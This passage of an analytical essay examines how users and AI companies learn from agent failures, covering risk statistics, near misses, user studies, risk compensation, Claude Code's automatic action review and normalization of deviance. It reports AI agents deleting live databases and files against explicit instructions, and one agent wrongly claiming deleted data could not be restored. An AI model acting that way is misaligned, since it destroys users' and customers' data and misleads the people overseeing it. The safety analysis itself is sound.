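| 300,000 | 30 years | 1 in 100,000 | $1 |

After a year without a failure, the user still can't rule out an expected loss 15 times what the agent saves. It would take 15 years to be confident that the agent at least breaks even, and 30 years to be confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. Nobody will collect a record that long, because developers replace their models every few months and each new one may fail at a different rate. The rule also assumes that the tasks stay the same, but users tend to give an agent harder work once they trust it.

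A user could reasonably object that nobody needs 95% confidence to use a tool, and that the developer's tests and other people's experience are also evidence. Other people's experience could solve the problem, because the 10,000 users in the example together run 300,000 tasks in about 26 hours. A developer who heard of every failure could learn in about a day what would take one user 30 years. But users mostly hear about other people's failures through news stories and social media posts, which rarely mention how many tasks went well, so readers have neither the odds that Hertwig and colleagues gave half of their students nor a sample from which to estimate them.

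### Near misses

Users might learn faster from failures that almost did severe damage. Suppose that users can reverse nine in ten of the $2 agent's deletions from a recent backup, and only the tenth costs $100,000. The agent would then delete something once in 10,000 tasks. A user would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one deletion in a year, but only a 10% chance of a permanent loss.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that people usually draw the wrong conclusion from near misses, which it defines as events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Managers tend to count near misses as successes, and so feel safer although the statistical risk has not changed. The security expert Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew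 Cronin, which found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to make riskier decisions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful.

When an engineer recovers quickly from an agent's mistake, it can be hard to tell luck from good preparation. If an agent deletes a database and an engineer who tests the backups every week restores it in ten minutes, the precautions worked, and the engineer has some reason to feel safe. If the only backup existed because someone happened to be moving files the night before, the company was lucky. The engineer loses ten minutes in either case and may come away with the same confidence in the agent. Whole organizations can also mistake luck for good preparation and ignore warnings for years.

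### What users do after a failure

The best evidence on how failures change users' minds about agents comes from a Microsoft study, *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 23 kinds of failure, from flattering the user to bypassing security controls. They then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, covering five kinds of failure per person. For each kind, participants said whether they had encountered it and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again, which produced 365 sets of ratings.

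Participants had encountered the failure in 187 cases. In another 114, they had not encountered it but thought it plausible. On scales from 1 to 5, those who had encountered a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who only thought it plausible, and were about 0.9 points more willing to delegate again.

Mittal and colleagues connect this result to the description-experience gap, but the explanation must be somewhat different. The students in Haifa underrated the large loss mainly because they had seen too little of it, and those who had seen more of it became more cautious. The Microsoft participants were less worried even though they had seen the failure. One likely reason is that most failures were mild and participants knew how to fix them. One participant described throwing away an agent's unwanted changes and redoing the work by hand, but rated the failure as only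 slightly serious.

The causation may also run the other way, because people who are keen on agents use them more and so meet more failures. The statistical model adjusted for some participants being more lenient than others, but that can't fully remove the problem. The researchers recruited people who used agents and gave them tasks very often, so people who had given up agents after a disaster were unlikely to be in the sample. The ratings are self-reported, and nearly half of the participants were software engineers. The study is therefore good evidence that regular users become relaxed about ordinary failures, but weak evidence about how they would react to a catastrophic one.

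More worryingly, its participants judged the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated security bypasses the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 people who judged them had encountered one. Leaks of private information came next, and 1 person in 14 had encountered one. But someone whose agent had bypassed a control or leaked a file might not know it, so these failures may be more common than participants reported.

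People also forget failures they do notice. When the researchers first asked participants to recall a failure unprompted, only half described a specific one. Thirteen of the 16 people who judged excessive flattery had encountered it, but nobody had mentioned it before being prompted. A user who judges an agent from memory therefore has an even smaller sample than their experience could provide.

Users who had experienced a failure most often mentioned giving the agent better instructions as a remedy (36% of cases). Many others checked its work by hand. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, although those who had experienced one also suggested this when the agent had exceeded its authority. Better instructions probably prevent many ordinary mistakes, but unlike limits on permissions, they work only if the agent follows them.

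Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's study of the agent found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

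Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems partly right, and it may be an improvement on approving every step, since Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They may even intervene less for the amount of work the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each request set off about 5 actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If long-standing users resemble these experts, they interrupt about 0.75 times per 100 actions,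 and new users about once:

5% / 5 = 1% and 9% / 12 = 0.75%

The comparison is rough, because someone can use Claude Code for months and still be a novice at a particular task. Users who had a disaster early on may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make long experience look more reassuring than it is.

Interruptions also deal mainly with everyday problems. Users stopped the agent to correct it or supply technical information in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. This kind of supervision works when a mistake unfolds slowly enough for someone to see it, but many deletions happen too quickly.

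### Four reported deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

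Lemkin publicly blamed Replit, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. Within days, Replit began automatically separating the database an agent works on from the live one. It also announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin kept building with Replit, which is consistent with the Microsoft results. But he had recovered the data and seen the company respond, so his case is weak evidence of how someone would react to a permanent loss.

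PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in April 2026. It was using Cursor, Anysphere's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent had a problem with login credentials during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the database, which took nine seconds. The agent reportedly had a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, and car rental companies that had never chosen to use the agent temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

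Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the loss on an entire industry rather than on one bad agent. He said the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building ways to make those connections safe.

The third loss became public in September 2026, in a Reddit post that its author later deleted, so the details rest on one developer's account. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of the developer's working files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had asked the agent to make and test corrections on copies of the files and to leave the originals alone. The test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the pointers and deleted the files they led to. It also damaged the local Git repository,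 which stores earlier versions and would normally let a developer recover lost work. The repository could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

The agent had completed ten similar jobs for the developer without trouble, and this was the eleventh. Ten clean jobs are very weak evidence. An agent that fails on a quarter of its jobs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row:

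0.75^10 ≈ 0.056

Even a much longer record might not have helped, because the danger came from the pointers and the earlier jobs may not have tested how the agent would handle them.

Neither Mallett nor InternetUA mentions any changes the agents' makers made in response, or says whether the users went back to agents. Both articles appeared soon after the losses, so the makers may have made changes later.

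The fourth case was probably not an agent's fault. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had erased a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, about a month before its premiere. According to the summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited material, and that hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start.

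TV4 then denied that an agent was responsible (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). It blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The producers had to edit the whole season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. TV4's explanation seems more credible than the unnamed sources' because it is unflattering to the people involved. The case suggests that human error can also destroy months of work. Anyone who saw only the first reports would have heard about an agent failure that probably never happened.

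In each of the other three cases, the agent had an instruction that should have prevented the deletion but didn't. This is a serious problem for users who have learned from ordinary failures to write better instructions. Replit's separation of databases is a stronger remedy because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Watching more closely wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, because someone would have had to notice the deletion and stop it within nine seconds.

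### Blaming the user

The developer who lost 48,218 files received more than 1,400 replies in five days, many of them unsympathetic. InternetUA quotes an automated summary of the discussion, according to which the developer had ignored basic good practice. Other users advised keeping a copy of files on a remote service such as GitHub before giving an agent access to them.

This was good advice, because a remote copy is cheap and would probably have turned the disaster into a near miss. Users also choose what an agent can access, so it is fair to hold them partly responsible. Blaming the user would have done a lot of good if everyone who read the discussion had then made a backup.

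But onlookers can also use the blame to explain why the same thing won't happen to them. The loss had at least two causes: the agent mishandled the pointers, and the developer had no separate copy. Someone with good backups can dismiss the second cause and may then forget the first, which could affect anyone who uses the same agent.

Suppose a fifth of users are careless and suffer half of all severe losses, and the average rate is one loss in 100,000 tasks. The careful four-fifths suffer the other half, so their rate is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the average, or one loss in 160,000 tasks. A careful user who knows the average rate exactly but believes careless people suffer nine-tenths of the losses will estimate their own rate at 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5% of the average, or one in 800,000, which is a fifth of their true risk. Many careless users will make a bigger mistake by counting themselves among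 the careful, much as most American drivers in Shariff and colleagues' study thought they drove more safely than average.

Each new story about a careless victim may then strengthen the belief that disasters happen to other people. Onlookers should learn more from Crane's explanation of the PocketOS loss, which was that the whole industry connects agents to live systems unsafely. If that is true, any company that has connected an agent to a live system has a reason to check its own arrangements. Crane did have an interest in spreading the blame, since PocketOS had chosen to use the agent.

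Who customers blame also affects what vendors do. A company whose customers blame one another for a deletion loses few sales and is under little pressure to redesign its product. Replit may have responded quickly because Lemkin had a large audience, and because it sells to people who can't program and could hardly expect them to set up a separate database. Claude Code's early users were mostly software engineers, who are more likely to fault a colleague for not having a backup.

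The public, by contrast, may blame agents in general, as Li and colleagues' results suggest. The same accident could then increase public support for regulation while the developers who give agents access carry on as before. Their own experience will probably lead them to give agents more autonomy, and even after a repairable loss, many will rewrite the agent's instructions and leave its access in place. A change to the product's default settings, like Replit's, can protect these developers even if they learn nothing from other people's accidents.

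## Risk compensation: whether safer agents are given more to do

Users may respond to a safer default like Replit's by giving the agent riskier work. Researchers use the term risk compensation when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. A developer who knows that an automatic check blocks an agent's most destructive commands might let it run overnight, or connect it to a live system that was off limits before. If enough users did this, safer agents could cause as much damage as the old ones, or more.

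### Peltzman, Wilde and inattention

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of the safety equipment the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s, including seat belts and padded instrument panels. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, so total deaths did not fall. He tentatively suggested that better-protected drivers drove more aggressively.

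In Peltzman's theory, the extra risk people take can cancel any share of the safety gain, and he estimated that it cancelled nearly all of it. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect.

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made a much stronger claim, that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to take. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this to a thermostat, which heats or cools a house until the temperature matches the setting. In this theory, drivers become more or less careful until the danger they perceive matches the danger they accept. Similarly, if a new cigarette were half as deadly, smokers who cared about their health as much as before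 would smoke twice as many.

Wilde's theory is about accidents per hour or per person, so accidents per mile can fall while people drive farther and faster. Applied to agents, it predicts that a user's yearly losses will return to their old level no matter how much safer automatic checks and backups make each task. Only a change in what users want would bring a lasting reduction, and the encyclopedia recommends rewarding people for avoiding accidents.

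The theory is hard to test. Hoyes et al. point out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that accident statistics can't show whether individuals have a target level of risk. If accidents fall and stay low, a supporter can always say that the target fell too.

Inattention can look like risk compensation, but it is a different problem. A developer who approves an agent's fiftieth request without reading it may just be bored, rather than convinced that the agent is safer. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, draws a related distinction between compensation, in which people accept a perceived risk in exchange for a benefit, and disinhibition, in which they lose their self-restraint, as a drunk person might. One sign of inattention is that people become careless even when nothing has made the activity safer. It also needs a different remedy, since asking a bored reviewer to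 approve more requests will probably make the problem worse.

### What drivers did with safer cars

Seat belts allow a fairly clean test of Peltzman's theory, because they protect only the people inside the car. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers wear them. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) looked for this pattern in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state passed a seat-belt law. Higher belt use significantly reduced deaths among people in cars but had no significant effect on deaths among people outside them.

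Some earlier studies had found compensation, but Cohen and Einav think those studies probably had cause and effect backwards. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so high belt use can coincide with many deaths even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using the new laws to isolate changes in belt use that were not caused by changes in danger. Without this correction, they reproduced some of the earlier results.

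Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Some of the difference could come from careless driving that harmed only the people in the car, which their test would miss. The last people to start wearing belts may also drive differently from everyone else.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5–9%. Most of the models showed no increase in deaths outside cars, but a few did, mainly those weighted by state population. A small amount of risk compensation is therefore still possible.

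Most studies of car safety rules in general also find that compensation is smaller than the safety benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the direct benefit of the equipment. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no compensation.

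In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006), Winston, Maheshri and Mannering surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them with their accident records for 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

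That inference goes beyond the data. Winston and colleagues did not observe anyone's speed, and their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Government engineers had expected early airbags to prevent about 20% of injuries. At that rate, an airbag in every car in the sample would have meant only about three fewer such accidents, too small a difference to detect.

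Risk compensation is easier to find when people notice a safety improvement and gain something by taking more risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that Australian drivers went about 3 km/h faster for every extra 30 cm of lane width. When Finnish researchers put reflector posts along randomly chosen stretches of highway, people drove faster in the dark and had no fewer accidents. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* similarly says that better brakes encourage people to speed up, while shatterproof windshields do not.

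Racing drivers have an especially strong reason to respond to extra safety by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. According to Econlib, a compulsory head and neck restraint in NASCAR, an American racing series, almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased the number of accidents per race.

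People who use agents at work are probably more like racing drivers than commuters in seat belts, because they gain something from every extra task. They can also respond far more to improved safety, since a developer can run 20 agents at once while a driver can only go somewhat faster. The road studies give good reason to reject Wilde's claim that compensation is always complete, but because of these differences we can't use them to predict how large it will be for agents.

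### When a safer agent does more harm

Whether compensation cancels the benefit of a safety measure depends on three quantities:

expected harm = *p* × *a*(*p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that a task ends in a catastrophic failure, *a*(*p*) is the number of tasks people give an agent that fails at that rate, and *L* is the average loss from a failure. If a safety measure changes *p*₀ to *p*₁, and exposure goes from *a*₀ to *a*₁ while *L* stays the same, then

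new harm / old harm = (*p*₁ / *p*₀) × (*a*₁ / *a*₀)

Harm falls only if this product is below 1, so exposure must rise by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls. The table shows this for the user of the $2 agent, who runs 10,000 tasks a year and expects to lose $10,000. A new safety check halves the failure rate to one in 200,000 tasks.

| User's response to the check | Tasks a year | Expected losses | Change in harm |
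|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent the same amount of work | 10,000 | $5,000 | −50% |
| Gives it half as much again | 15,000 | $7,500 | −25% |
| Gives it twice as much | 20,000 | $10,000 | None |
| Gives it three times as much | 30,000 | $15,000 | +50% |

Peltzman's theory is compatible with any of these responses, the last of which is a backfire, while Wilde's predicts the third. The economist David Henderson, writing for Econlib, compares the question to demand for an ordinary product. People buy more when the price falls, but their total spending rises only if their purchases grow by a larger factor than the price shrinks.

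*L* may not stay the same, because people who trust an agent tend to give it larger jobs. Suppose the user gives the safer agent half as much work again and also makes all of its jobs larger, so that any failure now costs $200,000 on average:

0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5

Expected harm then rises by 50%, even though exposure grew by less than the failure rate fell. *L* can also change suddenly. A user who gives an agent the live database instead of a copy may multiply the potential loss many times without running any extra tasks.

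More harm doesn't necessarily make the user worse off. With 30,000 tasks, the agent saves $60,000 and loses $15,000, for a net gain of $45,000, up from $10,000 before the check. Henderson similarly points out that a count of driving deaths leaves out the benefit of getting somewhere faster. If the agent's failures hurt the user's customers instead, those customers lose $5,000 a year more than before and may get none of the savings. A backfire therefore mainly endangers third parties and society.

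A safety measure should be blamed only for the extra use that it causes. In the incident figures that Trout and colleagues collected, use of AI grew much faster than incidents per use declined, so total incidents rose. But models were also improving and prices were falling, which may explain some of the growth in use. If a user would have tripled an agent's work anyway, a check that halves the failure rate still prevents half of the harm.

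### From permission prompts to automatic review

In August 2026, Anthropic combined a new safety measure in Claude Code with a large increase in autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14, without the usual requests for approval. Instead, an automatic check reviews the agent's actions and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

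The case for the change is that people had largely stopped reviewing. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though a careful reviewer would also approve most of them because most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, so they seem to have been more critical when a decision looked important. About half of those who used the agent from a command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

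Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It missed only six of the 143 that testers had refused.

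The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. It is inattention rather than risk compensation, because the commands had not become safer, although a run of harmless requests may have made testers more trusting.

Developers working on their own projects would probably do better than the testers, who had no code or data of their own to lose. Someone who reads every request carefully might beat the automatic check. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that replacing careful manual approval with the check was "arguably a regression". The company has since improved the check, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to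 live infrastructure themselves.

To see what happened in real work, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If these rates held for all sessions, the number of sessions would have to rise by a factor of

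6.3 / 2.4 ≈ 2.6

to cancel the gain. Longer sessions are already part of this comparison, because each rate covers everything that happened in a session, however long it lasted. The trial with paid testers would give a higher threshold of nearly eight, since they missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check missed 11%. The lower figure is probably more realistic because it comes from developers doing their own work.

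Among business customers, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into a project. If the number of sessions rose by the same amount and the average loss stayed the same, expected harm would still fall by about half:

1.25 × 2.4 / 6.3 ≈ 0.48

Pull requests are a poor measure of exposure, though, because they do not show what systems an agent can reach or how much damage it could do there. Anthropic advertises auto mode as a way to leave agents working for hours on large tasks, and one customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight. With 25% more sessions, the average loss would have to grow by a factor of only 2.1 to cancel the gain. That could easily happen if some users gave their agents access to live systems for the first time.

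The session rates are uncertain too. They cover only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic does not report what share of manual or auto mode sessions it flagged. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be equally common in both. Auto mode was optional in May and June, so more careful developers may have chosen it, just as safety-conscious drivers in Washington were more likely to buy cars with airbags. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

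*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that people can judge safety only in the context of use, not from how well a single component performs. By that standard, the 89% is a promising result for the automatic check but does not show how much damage Claude Code's users now suffer.

Anthropic could learn more from its own records. The switch on August 14 changed many users' settings at once, much as a seat-belt law does, while large organizations on the Enterprise plan kept the old default for longer. Comparing the two groups before and after that date would show how much longer agents ran, how often they reached live systems and whether severe losses per user fell. Anthropic has not published such a comparison or reported total exposure.

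Even that comparison couldn't fully separate risk compensation from convenience. Users may give Claude Code more work because they think it is safer, or just because it no longer interrupts them. The reason doesn't affect the amount of harm. A carmaker that fits better brakes leaves the choice of speed to the driver, but Anthropic added the check and removed the prompts in the same update. This suggests that compensation for agents will often begin with the developer.

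### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take the worry about growing losses much further in *AI Safety*, arguing that if AI threatens humanity's survival, making it safer could increase the danger. They present the argument as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone believes.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will soon fall and perhaps break some bones, but with it she will get high enough for the fall to kill her. Someone who knew all this should refuse her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

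1. A safety failure will certainly happen. The philosophers have in mind an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend this to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

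An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safety measure depends on fallible people, and because near-perfect safety, unlike destruction, requires great precision. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a brief lapse would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse would do more harm.

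Others reply to the second premise by accepting that AI will fail but seeking to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures have the same weaknesses and may also delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they concede that handles on the rock face could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall, so she might climb higher and still be hurt less.

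A third group of critics objects to judging everything by the first failure, because society might learn from it, the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or worse disasters might be coming regardless. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it is still right to save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the terrorist's attacks, and that a small disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a large one. They answer the point about learning by saying that if safety makes one climb worse, the same reasoning applies to every later climb.

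This last answer seems to me the weakest step because, unlike a climber who falls, the AI industry does not have to start over after a failure.

 After an accident, developers still have their models and usually keep improving them.

Suppose AI becomes more powerful every year, so that a failure would kill 10,000 people in the first year, 20,000 in the second, and so on. A safety measure halves the yearly chance of a failure.

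| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure each year | 50% | 25% |
| Average wait for the first failure | 2 years | 4 years |
| Average deaths in the first failure | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Average deaths over ten years if development continues after every failure | 275,000 | 137,500 |

If the first failure ended AI development for good, the safety measure would cause 20,000 more deaths on average. If development continued regardless, the same measure would prevent 137,500 deaths over ten years. The argument therefore works only if a small early failure prevents a large later one.

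That could happen if an early disaster led to a ban. In a later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means working hard for a ban after an accident, without causing or allowing the accident. But people who want a ban don't have to wait for a disaster. When Cappelen and colleagues presented the climbing argument on an online forum, one commenter objected that it overlooks the main safety measure some campaigners propose, which is to pause or halt development. Unlike chalk, a pause keeps the climber from going any higher.

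The argument is weak for today's agents because their severe failures mostly hurt one company or its customers, and users elsewhere carry on. Weaker safety measures would therefore cause more failures without stopping the climb. The chalk analogy still helps distinguish between safety measures. Automatic review is partly chalk, since it lets people leave agents alone for longer. Backups and separate test databases are more like a net, because they reduce the loss when an agent fails. If developers build them in by default, many users will hardly notice them and so will have little reason to take more risk. Automatic review will probably reduce severe losses per task, but total losses could still grow as agents take on more work, especially where someone other than the user pays for the failures.

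## Normalization of deviance and the break-ins of 2026

When an organization breaks one of its own safety rules and nothing bad follows, breaking the rule may start to seem normal. The organization can then come to take more risk even though its work is no safer. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It casts doubt on the idea that failures make agents safer, because people rarely react to a warning they have learned to see as routine. The 2026 break-ins, in which AI companies' agents entered real outside systems during tests, are the best evidence so far of whether this is happening at the companies that build agents.

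### The O-rings

Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets, failed on that cold morning. The night before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued against launching in freezing weather but lost (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, 2026).

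NASA had known for years that gas sometimes eroded the O-rings, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Its response followed a cycle:

1. After a flight, engineers found an anomaly, such as an eroded O-ring.
2. They analyzed it, perhaps made a repair, and concluded that the risk was acceptable.
3. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
4. That amount of damage became the new baseline, and only something worse counted as an anomaly.

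Vaughan told the documentary maker Retro Report that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". NASA kept flying while it worked on the joint, and waived the O-ring requirements so that a little erosion no longer violated them. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, which seemed to work because the shuttles kept returning.

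Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized one of NASA's analyses in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage reached the full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

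Small changes in a baseline add up quickly. Suppose that each review accepts 25% more damage than the last one did. After ten reviews, the limit is more than nine times the original:

1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

Because reviewers compare the tenth limit with the ninth, they can accept a limit that would probably alarm an outsider who compared it with the design.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight, and by the rule of three, the 24 safe flights before it could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 8. Yet Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

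### Tolerance, complacency and normalization

Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan thought this misdescribed the people involved. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She explained that the engineering analyses and the safe flights had convinced NASA's staff that it was safe to fly. They had also followed every prescribed procedure, according to the magazine *Astronomy*.

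Barkett and colleagues contrast this account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh what they could gain or lose by breaking a safety rule, then knowingly break it. Someone with a high risk tolerance may be making that kind of calculation. An individual can also become complacent without the organization's standard changing.

| | What the people involved believe | What changes over time | What might stop it |
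|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The danger is real but worth the benefit | Possibly nothing | A higher cost, such as an insurance premium |
| Individual complacency | The rule is right, but this case is probably fine | One person's attention | A reminder or an automatic check |
| Normalization of deviance | The practice is safe | The organization's standard | An outsider who compares the practice with the original standard |

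Suppose a company requires an engineer to review every change an agent makes to its live software. One busy Friday, an engineer lets a small wording change through without review, and nothing breaks. The team discusses it and reasonably decides to exempt wording changes. A few months later it exempts page layouts, and then minor bug fixes. By the end of the year, the agent is changing the payment system without review, and although the team approved each exemption in writing, nobody ever decided to accept that risk.

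Relaxing a rule isn't always a mistake, since some rules are too strict. Anthropic also departed from an earlier standard when it replaced most of Claude Code's requests for approval with an automatic check. But it had tested the check against human reviewers, which is better evidence than a run of sessions in which nothing happened to go wrong. NASA relied heavily on successful flights and discounted the eroded O-rings, which were evidence of danger.

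### "It hasn't burned me yet"

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI agents in an essay published before the break-ins. The programmer Simon Willison recommended it in December 2025 in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), quoting its argument that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it isn't, and let it trigger actions with serious consequences. Because this usually goes well, companies gradually relax their guard or drop human oversight. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

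Rehberger was especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. A clean record is even less informative about this risk than about others. If an agent handles 10,000 emails and none contains an attack, the user learns something about its ordinary mistakes but nothing about how it would respond to an attacker.

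Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care about the problem until an attack did enough economic damage to make headlines. In his review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), he admitted to running coding agents without approval requests "all the time", despite knowing the risks well. "It hasn't burned me yet", he wrote, and added that this was the problem.

Willison's habit looks more like risk tolerance than normalization as Vaughan defines it, because he still thinks it is dangerous. He also has some awareness that a lucky record could be distorting his judgment. Normalization would come later, if a company full of people with the same habit taught a new hire that this was how to run an agent.

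### Whether there was a standard to break

One objection is that a new technology has no settled safety standard to deviate from. NASA had mature procedures, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 before two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019. Companies have no comparable experience to draw on when deciding how much access an agent should have.

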